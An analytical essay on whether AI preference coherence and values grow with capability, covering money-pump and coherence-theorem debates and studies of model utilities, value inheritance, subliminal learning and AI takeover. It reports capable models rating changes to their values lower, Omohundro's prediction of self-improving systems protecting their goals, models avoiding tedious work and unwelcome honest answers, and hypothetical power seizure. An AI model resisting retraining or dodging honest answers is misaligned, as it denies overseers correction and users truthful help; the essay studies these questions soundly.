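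In a reply, one of the study's authors agreed with some of the criticism, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still present the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of an unintended goal. The dispute leaves the finding about longer reasoning largely intact, since even according to the critique, the paper could fairly have reported it.

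### Why preference cycles can fall at the same time

Error-incoherence and preference cycles can move in opposite directions. Error-incoherence describes only the make-up of a model's errors, so it can rise even as variance falls, as in the example above. A similar fall in the variability of a model's forced choices would normally produce fewer cycles.

The two measures also use different standards. Researchers can count cycles without deciding which outcome is best, but they need a correct answer to measure error-incoherence. A model could rank outcomes without cycles and still make scattered mistakes in software repairs, because it can rank outcomes consistently without knowing how to fix the code.

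Coherence is also harder to maintain over longer tasks. A model answers a forced choice with one letter, but an agent may take hundreds of actions, each of which can send it off course. Because people now give better models longer tasks, a model can be more reliable at each step and still go astray more often over a whole task. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step and never recovers. Over 10 steps, it goes astray about 10% of the time. A better model with half that chance per step goes astray about 39% of the time on a task of 100 steps.

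The reverse is also possible, because a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can keep working towards a goal however long the task is. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train for this. But pursuing an assigned goal, such as passing a set of software tests, is different from returning to the same goals when nobody has assigned any. Forced choices test preferences without sustained action, and most of the tasks used to measure error-incoherence test sustained action towards a goal that someone else has set. A default successor with settled values would need to act on its own preferences over long periods, and neither trend measures that.

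## Is there a theoretical reason for coherence to keep growing?

Extrapolating a trend is safer when its cause is known. One proposed cause of growing coherence is that agents with incoherent preferences lose things they want. If more capable agents are better at avoiding such losses, coherence should grow with capability. Writers on AI have defended versions of this argument since at least 2007, and others have found serious flaws in it.

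### Paying to go in a circle

The argument starts from the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent has an apple and $1, and will pay one cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and 97 cents. After 33 rounds, it has the apple and one cent.

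The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing every trade) is better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

This simple pump works only on an agent that considers each trade by itself. Suppose the agent knows the three offers in advance, and the offers stop once it refuses one. It can work out that if it trades the quince for the pear, it will go on to trade the pear for the apple. Since it prefers the quince to the apple, it stops at the quince. It has paid one cent for something it prefers to what it started with, even though its preferences are still circular. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents that plan ahead, but the example shows that foresight can sometimes protect an agent without making its preferences more coherent.

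### From money pumps to rational agents

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the money pump argument to make a prediction about AI. His paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) argues that systems able to improve themselves will converge on the kind of agent described in economics textbooks. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, sets out the reasoning.

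Omohundro assumes a system that pursues a goal and can change its own software or hardware. Any such change affects everything the system does afterwards, so it has good reason to study itself and state its goals clearly first. In doing so, it will find preferences that waste its resources, such as circular ones, and will remove them unless that would take too many resources. The limit of this process is an agent that maximises expected utility.

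Markets and evolution also select against irrational behaviour, but only where a competitor is already exploiting it. A system examining its own design can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, so Omohundro expects self-improvement to remove more irrationality. He also expects the result to last, because a system that let its utility function change would, with a few exceptions, do worse by its current one.

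Omohundro notes in the talk that an agent made of many parts can be irrational as a whole because its parts conflict, even if each part is rational. This is relevant to the finding by Chawla and colleagues that a model's choices can look like a mixture of several orderings. For such a model, self-improvement would mean settling the conflict between the orderings. But Omohundro's argument is about what a system that already has goals would do about contradictions in them, and it doesn't explain where the goals come from.

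Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more generally in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that any agent that never follows a dominated strategy must behave as if it had a utility function, whether or not it can modify itself.

In one of his examples, a trader named Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. She lost them because she paid 4 apples per orange and then sold oranges for less. This couldn't have happened if she had traded at a consistent rate.

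Another example extends the point to gambles. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the two preferences require

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. To exploit this, Yudkowsky imagines a coin flip that decides whether the person gets to play. Before the flip, the person has a 50% chance of $1m and pays a penny to switch to a 45% chance of $5m. If the person gets to play, the choice is between a 90% chance of $5m and a certain $1m, and the person pays another penny to switch back.

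Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he argues that any contradictions left in a very capable AI will be ones that humans are not clever enough to notice, so the AI will look coherent to us. If he is right, researchers who run tests like those described in earlier sections, with a few thousand questions, should eventually stop finding preference cycles.

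### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that having a utility function implies much less than it seems to. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows how to construct a utility function that any agent maximises perfectly. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

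Under this function, the agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores as high. Such a function exists for a robot that only twitches. One also exists for the agent that pays three cents to get its apple back, because the function gives the highest score to that series of trades.

This works because the utility function ranks whole histories. The money pump argument assumes that the agent cares only about which fruit and how much money it ends up with, but the mathematics doesn't require that. Shah concludes that knowing an agent is intelligent, and therefore coherent, isn't enough to infer that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense. The argument doesn't rule out people building goal-directed AI on purpose.

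The same issue arises when researchers measure coherence. A model that always picks the first option seems to contradict itself when they swap the order. But if "a kayak, listed first" and "a kayak, listed second" count as different outcomes, its choices are consistent. Researchers reasonably avoid this problem by deciding in advance which differences matter. A cycle count therefore tests whether a model's preferences are coherent over outcomes as the researchers define them, which is a stronger condition than having some utility function.

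Ronny Fernandez accepts the logic but argues in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that an agent will seem goal-directed if it is useful to model it as a utility maximiser. This isn't useful for the twitching robot, because its movements can be described more briefly without a utility function. By this standard, the 2025 study found something substantial, since one set of fitted scores predicts most of a model's choices. But those choices are one-letter answers, and the results on effort and long tasks give little reason to think the scores would predict much else.

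### A force towards coherence

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace first argues that coherence can make some behaviours much more likely than others even if it rules none out, so logical possibility is the wrong standard.

Second, an agent can look coherent from outside while its motives conflict. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually.

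Grace gives a similar example with an AI assistant. It agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and gets less than the $5 membership offered. One can use Shah's construction to excuse this by supposing that the assistant wanted exactly that sequence. But if it wants a good membership and more money in the bank, it has reason to change how it makes decisions.

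There are three main routes by which such reasons could change an AI system:

- Self-reform. The agent corrects its own preferences. According to AI Impacts, it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, respond by wanting to be more coherent, and be able to alter its preferences.
- Design and selection. Developers or a training process make the agent more coherent. This requires that the inconsistency shows up in something they measure or care about, and that they can change it.
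- Competitive advantage. Coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones. This requires situations in which incoherence actually costs an agent something, and a process by which the agents that lose out become less common or less influential.

Grace works out only the first route in detail. An agent may not meet the condition of wanting to be more coherent. If its preferences go in a circle, it approves of every trade in the money pump, so it might conclude that losing three cents was worth it. Its preferences alone don't determine whether it should give up one of them or accept the loss.

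Grace also suggests that reform makes agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, because they stop undoing their own work. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities wastes much of its effort, even if none of them tries to thwart the others. Reform also probably starts from what the agent already cares about. If an agent trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for an elaborate sequence of trades. Grace presents these claims about how reform would usually go as hypotheses, and they are plausible.

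No one knows how strong the force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture and still fail the test with the $1 million and $5 million gambles. Grace warns against reading too much into this, because computers have quickly mastered other things that took humans a very long time. Still, the argument implies only that coherence should grow, and an extrapolation also needs a rate of growth.

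### Can an agent safely leave some options unranked?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examines the theorems that writers on AI usually cite and finds that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the source of the expected utility property, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing the same third gamble into two options doesn't reverse the preference between them) and continuity. It doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by violating them. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into guaranteed losses, but they concern its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The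 complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument for expected utility, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley focuses on completeness, which fails when an agent has what he calls a preferential gap between two options. The agent neither prefers one option nor ranks them equal, so slightly improving one may not make the agent prefer it. For example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with a dollar.

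A money pump could exploit such an agent. Call the egg with a dollar A, the album B, and the egg alone A−. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. It starts with A. Offered B in exchange for A, it may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. Offered A− in exchange for B, it may accept again. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg but has lost the dollar.

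But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. It can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When it trades A for B, it turns down A. It likes A− less than A, so it then refuses to swap B for A−.

The rule is a solution only if it never forces the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, so the agent must take C even though it prefers B. If its strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than the one it turned down. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A and never faced the choice. Thornley therefore concludes that no money pump for completeness can exploit an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences.

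The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those arguments no longer apply to it.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the post's title was wrong, and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of showing that incomplete preferences are exploitable. The complaint about the title is partly a dispute over words, since the theorems exist and Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" loosely for any result linking the absence of self-defeating behaviour to some consistency property. The question about completeness is more important, because an agent might have reasons to complete its preferences even if nobody can exploit it.

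Suppose an agent cares about paintings and forests but has no exchange rate between them. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One saves 10 paintings but loses 1 acre of forest, and the other saves 10 acres but loses 1 painting. Each offer falls in a preferential gap, so the agent may refuse whichever one arrives. But a policy of accepting either gains it an average of 4.5 paintings and 4.5 acres, because (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. An agent that plans ahead would prefer this policy by its own standards.

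After adopting the policy, the agent acts as if a painting were worth between 0.1 and 10 acres. Other pairs of offers, with terms closer together, would narrow the range. So an agent that chooses its policies far enough in advance could behave almost exactly like a utility maximiser, even though nothing in its original preferences determined the exchange rate. An agent that refuses both offers never loses anything it had, so this isn't a money pump. But it suggests that incomplete preferences are less stable in agents that plan over many uncertain situations than Thornley's rule alone would imply.

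Thornley's argument also makes coherence harder to measure. An agent must remember its past choices to follow the protective rule, but researchers normally ask a language model each question separately. Suppose a model with the preferences above always chooses A over A− and otherwise chooses at random. It will choose B over A half the time and A− over B half the time, so it will produce a cycle in a quarter of trials. A model that answers every question at random produces cycles at the same rate, so counting cycles would not distinguish the two, even if the first model could never lose money when it remembers its trades.

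### Values that depend on context

Alternatively, a competent agent may have many values, each of which matters only in some situations. Some alignment researchers describe AI systems as having "shards", separate motivations whose interactions determine what the agent does. Similarly, a person can be fiercely competitive at chess and generous with friends without feeling a need to derive both from one principle.

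Preferences can depend on context without being incoherent. Grace notes that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no internal reason to change, if the day really matters to it. If the creature is an AI, though, pressure for consistency can come from the person using it. If that person thinks $13 is too much for a red ball and the AI buys one for $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of them together have done badly.

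Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, gives a reason why such a patchwork might not last. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do this with beliefs, as when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The clearest example for values is utilitarianism, whose followers start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

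According to Ngo, the outcome depends on a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning the tendency to keep existing values. Neural networks are known to favour simple solutions, and common training techniques such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small, strengthen this bias. Developers may also reward models for explaining their intentions briefly, which would favour intentions that are easy to explain. Each training step changes a network only slightly, which favours conservatism, as does developers' practical interest in models that don't suddenly change their behaviour.

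The reply to shard theory is that bargaining between values can leave some of them with almost no power. A person might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it is useful, and start lying. If an AI system changed in a similar way, its earlier behaviour would be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

The main objection is that an agent has no obvious reason to systematize its values. In the comments on *Value systematization*, one critic argued that an agent that values X, Y and Z gains nothing by replacing them with a simpler value W. It might use W as a shortcut in its calculations, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that values such as honesty and kindness are often underdefined. They don't settle what to do when they conflict, or even what counts as lying. He argued that a capable mind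 should be able to notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent could resolve a conflict by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, kindness comes first". Expertise often develops this way, with rules becoming more detailed and less explicit over time. I find this a strong reply, because conflicts give an agent a reason to decide which value wins, but not to do so with one simple principle. A model with a thousand well-chosen exceptions could have as few preference cycles as one with a single overriding goal, so falling cycle rates are not evidence of systematisation.

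Ngo calls the idea speculative and expects AI systems to systematise less than humans do, because human brains are under more pressure to save space. He also describes an opposing process, value concretisation. If a system that values acquiring resources is trained only where money is available, the broader value may narrow to valuing money. Even humans seem to systematise selectively, since people argue about consistent moral principles but few look for a unified theory of which foods they like.

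### Do current models face these pressures?

Self-reform seems to have played almost no part in the trends measured so far. In the 2025 study, each question came in a separate prompt, so a model never saw two contradictory answers together and had no penalty for contradicting itself. A deployed model also normally can't change its own parameters. A model with a reasoning mode could notice a contradiction within one conversation and correct its answer, but the correction would usually disappear when the conversation ended. This would change in systems with lasting memories or systems that help train their successors.

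Design and selection are a more realistic route to coherence, but they mostly act on how a model carries out tasks rather than on its preferences between outcomes. Training rewards correct answers, helpful replies and completed tasks. An agent that repeatedly undoes its own work will finish fewer software tasks, so training should make it pursue its assigned goal more consistently. A model that prefers a kayak to a carbon tax, the tax to a horse, and the horse to the kayak faces no comparable penalty. Training for consistency across different wordings targets preferences more directly, though a model can learn to ignore irrelevant wording without resolving any conflict between its values.

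Models currently compete to meet the wants of customers and developers. Someone choosing a coding assistant has no reason to check whether its preferences over world events are transitive. If an AI agent buys and sells for its users, however, other traders could make money by exploiting inconsistencies in its preferences. That should make the agent consistent about prices and costs, but it could still have unsettled preferences about anything it never trades.

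The money pump therefore probably doesn't explain why coherence rose with capability in the 2025 study, because the models it tested had almost nothing to lose. Better comprehension, weaker position bias and changes in post-training are more likely causes. The trend is poor evidence that the pressures the theory describes exist, and the theory gives little reason to expect the same trend to continue.

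### What the accounts predict

| Account | Prediction for far more capable systems | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Close to expected utility maximisation, with goals that the system protects | Existing goals and the ability to redesign itself |
| Yudkowsky | No incoherence that humans could spot | Enough optimisation to remove visible waste |
| Shah | No particular behaviour follows from intelligence alone | What people choose to build |
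| Grace | More coherent and probably more goal-directed, by an unknown amount | Costs that reach the agent, its makers or its competitors |
| Thornley | Possibly incomplete preferences, without exploitation | Foresight and a memory of refused options |
| Ngo | Fewer, simpler and broader values | Simplicity outweighing conservatism |

These predictions conflict less than they seem to. Shah is arguing about what coherence logically implies and Grace about what is likely, so both can be right. Thornley and Yudkowsky could both be right about visible waste, since Thornley's agent doesn't waste anything either. They disagree about whether a capable system would have a complete ranking of its options. Researchers could test that by slightly improving one option, provided they let the system remember its earlier choices. Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis that more intelligent agents become less coherent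 is harder to reconcile with the others, unless the growing incoherence would take too much effort to remove.

The accounts also differ on when coherence would grow. If Grace's pressures act mainly through training and competition, coherence could rise gradually as AI agents handle more money and longer tasks. Omohundro's argument implies that coherence would change little until a system can inspect and redesign itself, and might then change rapidly. If he is right, measurements on models that can't redesign themselves would give little warning of that change, whether they showed a steep trend or none.

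## Do current trends show what more capable descendants would value?

Even if preference coherence keeps growing with capability, that trend alone can't show what a far more capable AI would value. Researchers have also measured how the content of models' preferences changes with capability. Those results apply to a successor only if new models inherit the preferences of older ones.

### The opposite agent

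Take an agent that chooses x over y with probability P(x ≻ y), and imagine a second agent that reverses all its choices:

P′(x ≻ y) = 1 − P(x ≻ y)

Suppose one agent has utility function U and a second has −U. Every preference cycle in the first agent is reversed in the second, so both have the same number of cycles. If the first agent makes a choice 80% of the time, the second makes it 20% of the time, which is equally far from 50%, so they are equally decisive. U fits the first agent's choices as well as −U fits the second's, because the predictions and the choices are both reversed. If the first agent's utility for a lottery L equals the expected utility of its outcomes o, the same is true of the second, since U(L) = E[U(o)] implies −U(L) = E[−U(o)].

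An agent that ranks a fall in global poverty above an asteroid impact therefore gets the same scores on all these measures as an agent with the reverse ranking, which prefers the asteroid. The 500 outcomes in the 2025 study can be ranked from best to worst in about 10^1134 ways, and every one of these rankings is complete and transitive.

Ajayi and colleagues' ladder test is an exception because it depends on a judgment about which steps are improvements. An agent with the opposite preferences would fail on every curve that wasn't flat. Ladder scores therefore measure both coherence and agreement with that judgment.

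Still, in practice, the training that makes models more coherent could also push them towards particular values. Finding out requires looking at what the models prefer.

### What more capable models prefer

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, a pattern they call utility convergence. They compared the models' scores for the same outcomes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose with MMLU accuracy, even between models from different developers. On 150 US policy proposals, most models clustered on the political left. The researchers suggest that overlapping training text helps drive the convergence.

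Part of the convergence could come from cleaner measurements. Suppose two models' true utilities have a correlation of 0.9, but half the variation in each model's fitted utilities is noise. The measured correlation will then be only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If noise were only 5% of the variation, it would be about 0.86. Weaker models answer less consistently, so their fitted utilities are probably noisier, and they would look less alike even if their underlying preferences were just as similar. Fitting each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of its answers, would show how large this effect is.

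The researchers labelled each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and whether that power was coercive, meaning that it relied on physical force. More capable models generally gave lower scores to outcomes that offered coercive power, although a few capable models still scored them highly. Interest in non-coercive power was moderate and didn't change with capability. Noise can't easily explain both results, because less noise should also have strengthened the relationship between non-coercive power and the models' scores.

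The study also measured models' willingness to accept a change in their values. Suppose a model scores a fall in poverty at 2 and a kayak at 0.5. The researchers describe a future in which the model prefers the kayak, a reversal of size 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and ask the model to compare that future with other outcomes. Across many such pairs, they calculate the correlation between the size of the reversal and the model's score for the future containing it. This correlation falls as capability rises, so more capable models rate large reversals lower relative to small ones.

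Mazeika and colleagues say that this result doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. It is close to what Omohundro predicts for an agent that judges the future by its present utility function. It could also be partly a by-product of coherence, because noisy scores would hide the same objection to value changes in weaker models.

The researchers also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount 1 to 60 months later. The more capable a model was, the better its choices fit a hyperbolic curve, which also describes how people choose. On such a curve, a reward n months away might be worth 1/(1 + n) of its full value. An agent with this curve takes $1,000 now over $1,500 next month, which is worth only $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth about $107 and $77. If it keeps using the same curve, it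 will switch to the $1,000 as the dates approach. So models can become more consistent in their preferences about outcomes while moving towards the inconsistency people show about time.

The study's exchange rates between lives, such as roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life in GPT-4o, give another reason not to read content directly from fitted utilities. The researchers fit the utility of saving N lives as a ln N + b. If two nationalities have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is

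N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

The slope measures how much the number of lives matters to the model. A gap of 0.46 between b₁ and b₂ gives a rate of about 1.6 to 1 if the slope is 1, but 10 to 1 if the slope is 0.2. A shocking rate can therefore come from a small preference between nationalities combined with weak sensitivity to the number of lives.

### Tedious work and preferred jobs

Wang and colleagues found trends in the kinds of work that models choose. In one experiment, the model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Half the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. They measured tedium aversion by how much more the model favoured the shorter version for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output.

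Tedium aversion rose with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure was not significant (p = 0.10). In the reasoning models, the trend came partly from a growing preference for longer creative tasks.

Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so Wang and colleagues consider this preference emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain it. Another possible explanation is that the tedious tasks have right answers and the creative ones don't. A list of 160 temperatures gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake as a list of 80, and a more capable model may be better at anticipating this.

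In the experiment with professional tasks, models generally favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate and retail. Preferences between industries tended to be similar among strong models and similar among weak ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different training, or that some preferences emerge with capability. Only the second explanation gives a reason to expect still more capable models to share the preferences of today's strong ones.

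How similar the models look also depends on what they are doing. When they could write about anything, a language model labelled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative". When the models had tools and free time, their interests diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical visualisations, for example, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

### Judging a successor by these trends

The growing aversion to coercive power should reassure anyone who fears that a successor would seize power violently. But objections to changed values are also growing, so a system that never uses force might still object to being retrained. That should worry anyone who wants people to be able to correct an AI's mistakes.

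Whether that objection is bad depends on the values it protects. A successor's attachment to its values would help preserve good ones but make bad ones harder to fix. Convergence on good values would give AI systems less to fight over, but if the systems shared a flaw, replacing one model with another wouldn't remove it.

Tedium aversion is also ambiguous. Capable models' choice of longer creative tasks might please someone who hopes that AI successors will have interests of their own, while someone who wants a reliable steward might see a worker that avoids necessary but boring jobs. Wang and colleagues describe these preferences as neither aligned nor misaligned, but private, much like those of individual people. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, which is a clearer concern for stewardship.

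The results on power and changed values come from stated preferences, while the results on work come from revealed preferences. Revealed preferences are stronger evidence about behaviour, but the ones here involve decisions that matter much less.

### What a new model could inherit

A new generation of models is often a new network, so any preferences it shares with the previous one must come from what their training has in common. Much of that is human writing, which gives some reason to expect their preferences to be similar.

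In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the relationships among internal representations of values were similar across four models from the Olmo and Qwen families. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. For each value, they compared a model's activations for responses that supported it with those for responses that opposed it, then measured which values had similar representations. The resulting patterns had an average correlation of 0.84 across the four models.

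Early evidence suggests that different networks organise values in much the same way, but it doesn't show that they prioritise the same values. Two agents could represent honesty as close to integrity even if one pursued those values and the other avoided them.

Older models can also influence newer ones through the text they write. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, even though the data contained no reference to them. This effect is called subliminal learning.

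Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* whether ordinary prose can have the same effect. They prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase text on unrelated subjects. Training a student model on the paraphrases increased its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference also increased when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a developer could not rely on reading the data to prevent this.

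These experiments are weaker evidence that a student model would inherit its teacher's settled values. The teacher's preference came from a prompt, so the student picked up a role the teacher was playing. A favourite animal is also a trivial preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network fixed. If that is right, the effect may not carry over to the full training of a new generation.

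Distillation may pass on preferences more directly, but it usually runs from a more capable model to a smaller one. It therefore gives little reason to expect a more capable successor to resemble its predecessor.

### Retraining and its side effects

Developers can also change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly. A real assembly brings together a representative group of citizens to discuss a contentious issue. In the simulation, language models played citizens whose profiles were drawn from US census data. Llama was trained to give each answer about as often as the simulated assembly did.

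The retraining raised Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%, removing about 65% of the disagreements. It also reduced the model's political bias. The new ranking predicted the model's open-ended answers slightly less well than the old one had, as the share that matched the top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

If simple fine-tuning can do this, a model's ranking before such training is a poor guide to its ranking afterwards. The experiment used a small model, though, and more capable ones could be harder to change. A model can object to a change in its answers without being able to prevent it, so more capable models' stronger objection to changed values doesn't show that they are harder to change.

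Changing one value can also shift others, as Liu and colleagues found by training separate copies of their four models on individual values. They then put each copy in scenarios where two values conflicted, such as honesty and kindness. Let a be how strongly the original model acts on some other value, from 0 to 1, and a′ the figure after training. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

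G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

If training a model to be honest raises its kindness score from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap. If the score instead falls to 0.3, G is −0.5.

People can't easily predict these effects from what the values mean. The similarity of two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with the measured effects, compared with 0.45 for the similarity of their internal representations. No similarity measure could score above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty can affect kindness more than the reverse. So a developer could publish a list of values for the next model and still be wrong about what else the training would change.

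Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted text contradicting those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its trained values. Models returned to them more often when the six values had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Liu and colleagues call such a set of values "coherent", which is different from preference coherence. This suggests that how well a successor keeps its values may depend partly on which values developers train together.

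### Different personas, different preferences

A single model can have several sets of preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to carry out. They compared the default assistant persona with other prompted personas, including an "evil" one. In Gemma, the correlation between the assistant's preferences and the evil persona's was −0.146, so knowing what one prefers is almost no help in predicting what the other prefers. If the evil persona were the assistant's exact opposite, the correlation would be −1.

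The personas have something in common internally. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe on the assistant's activations to predict how much it liked each task. The probe also predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.243. The researchers could change the assistant's chance of choosing one task over another from about 1% to 99% by adding the probe's direction to the activations for the first task and subtracting it from those for the second. The same direction strongly affected the other personas' choices.

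This goes beyond the probes in the 2025 study, which nobody had used to change a model's choices. It suggests that Gemma has an internal representation of how good an option is, and that what counts as good depends on the persona. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences shared across personas and found no clear sign of one. Some people think a single underlying agent is behind all of a model's personas, and such an agent might have shared preferences of this kind.

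If so, a capability trend measured in the default persona is a trend in one character, which developers deliberately create through post-training. The trend would be a poor guide to a successor that mostly played another role, or whose developers gave it a different character.

### The hopeful case from today's models

Writers on AI succession tend to argue from how models behave and how developers train them, rather than from coherence. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), for example, Tom Davidson argues that today's models are kinder, more honest and less selfish than people. He thinks this is because evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, while developers try to reward models only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely.

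Davidson is asking about an AI that has seized power rather than a typical one, which suggests that some of its training failed. He thinks the failure would mostly be in corrigibility, the willingness to accept human control, and that the system could still have fairly good values. The results of Mazeika and colleagues on coercive power and changed values fit this distinction quite well, because they show that the two traits can move separately. A default successor might also gain influence gradually without seizing power, and then there would be less reason to assume that its training had failed.

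He also warns against extrapolating from current models. Future training may consist mostly of automated tasks, such as programming and playing games, with rewards for success. This could favour drives such as making constant progress and avoiding anything unnecessary for the task. An AI with mainly these drives might do little that people would value, although he still expects some good values to survive.

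Tedium aversion complicates this prediction. Training on automated tasks should favour models that get through boring work, yet the more capable models in the study by Wang and colleagues avoided it more. This suggests that preferences don't simply follow from what developers reward, though it doesn't refute Davidson, who is writing about future training.

A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, the original LessWrong version of the essay, objected that people also talk more nicely than they act, and that AI agents with similar powers and incentives would behave in many of the same ways. The objection is hard to dismiss because most evidence of models' good values comes from conversations in which they give up nothing by being nice.

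### Would default successors keep human values?

Matthew Barnett is hopeful for a different reason. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he expects even AIs that don't share human preferences to learn values similar, but not identical, to ours from human writing. He sees little reason to expect them to have an arbitrary goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. The later 2025 study's finding of utility convergence seems to support his view, especially if the cause is shared training text.

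Barnett quotes Paul Christiano, a more doubtful AI alignment researcher. Christiano thinks people trust their AI descendants because they imagine them as children, when comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing its version of profit. Convergence doesn't rule this out, because companies that train similar models for similar customers could produce similar corporate values.

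In the comments on Barnett's essay, Rohin Shah used a simple model to explain why he would still favour human control. Suppose there are a million possible values. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including Shah's own, and gives each equal weight, so his gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds S values drawn at random. The chance that his is among them is S/1,000,000, and it would then get a weight of 1/S. Its expected weight is therefore

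S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

This is a thousand times less than under human control. The comparison depends on the assumption that the AI's values are a fresh random draw, which is what Barnett disputes. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that the AI inherits humanity's whole set of values. The expected weight is then

q/1,000 + (1 − q)/1,000,000

If q is 10%, this comes to about 1 in 10,000. Even this modest chance of inheritance is a hundred times better than the random draw, though still ten times worse than human control.

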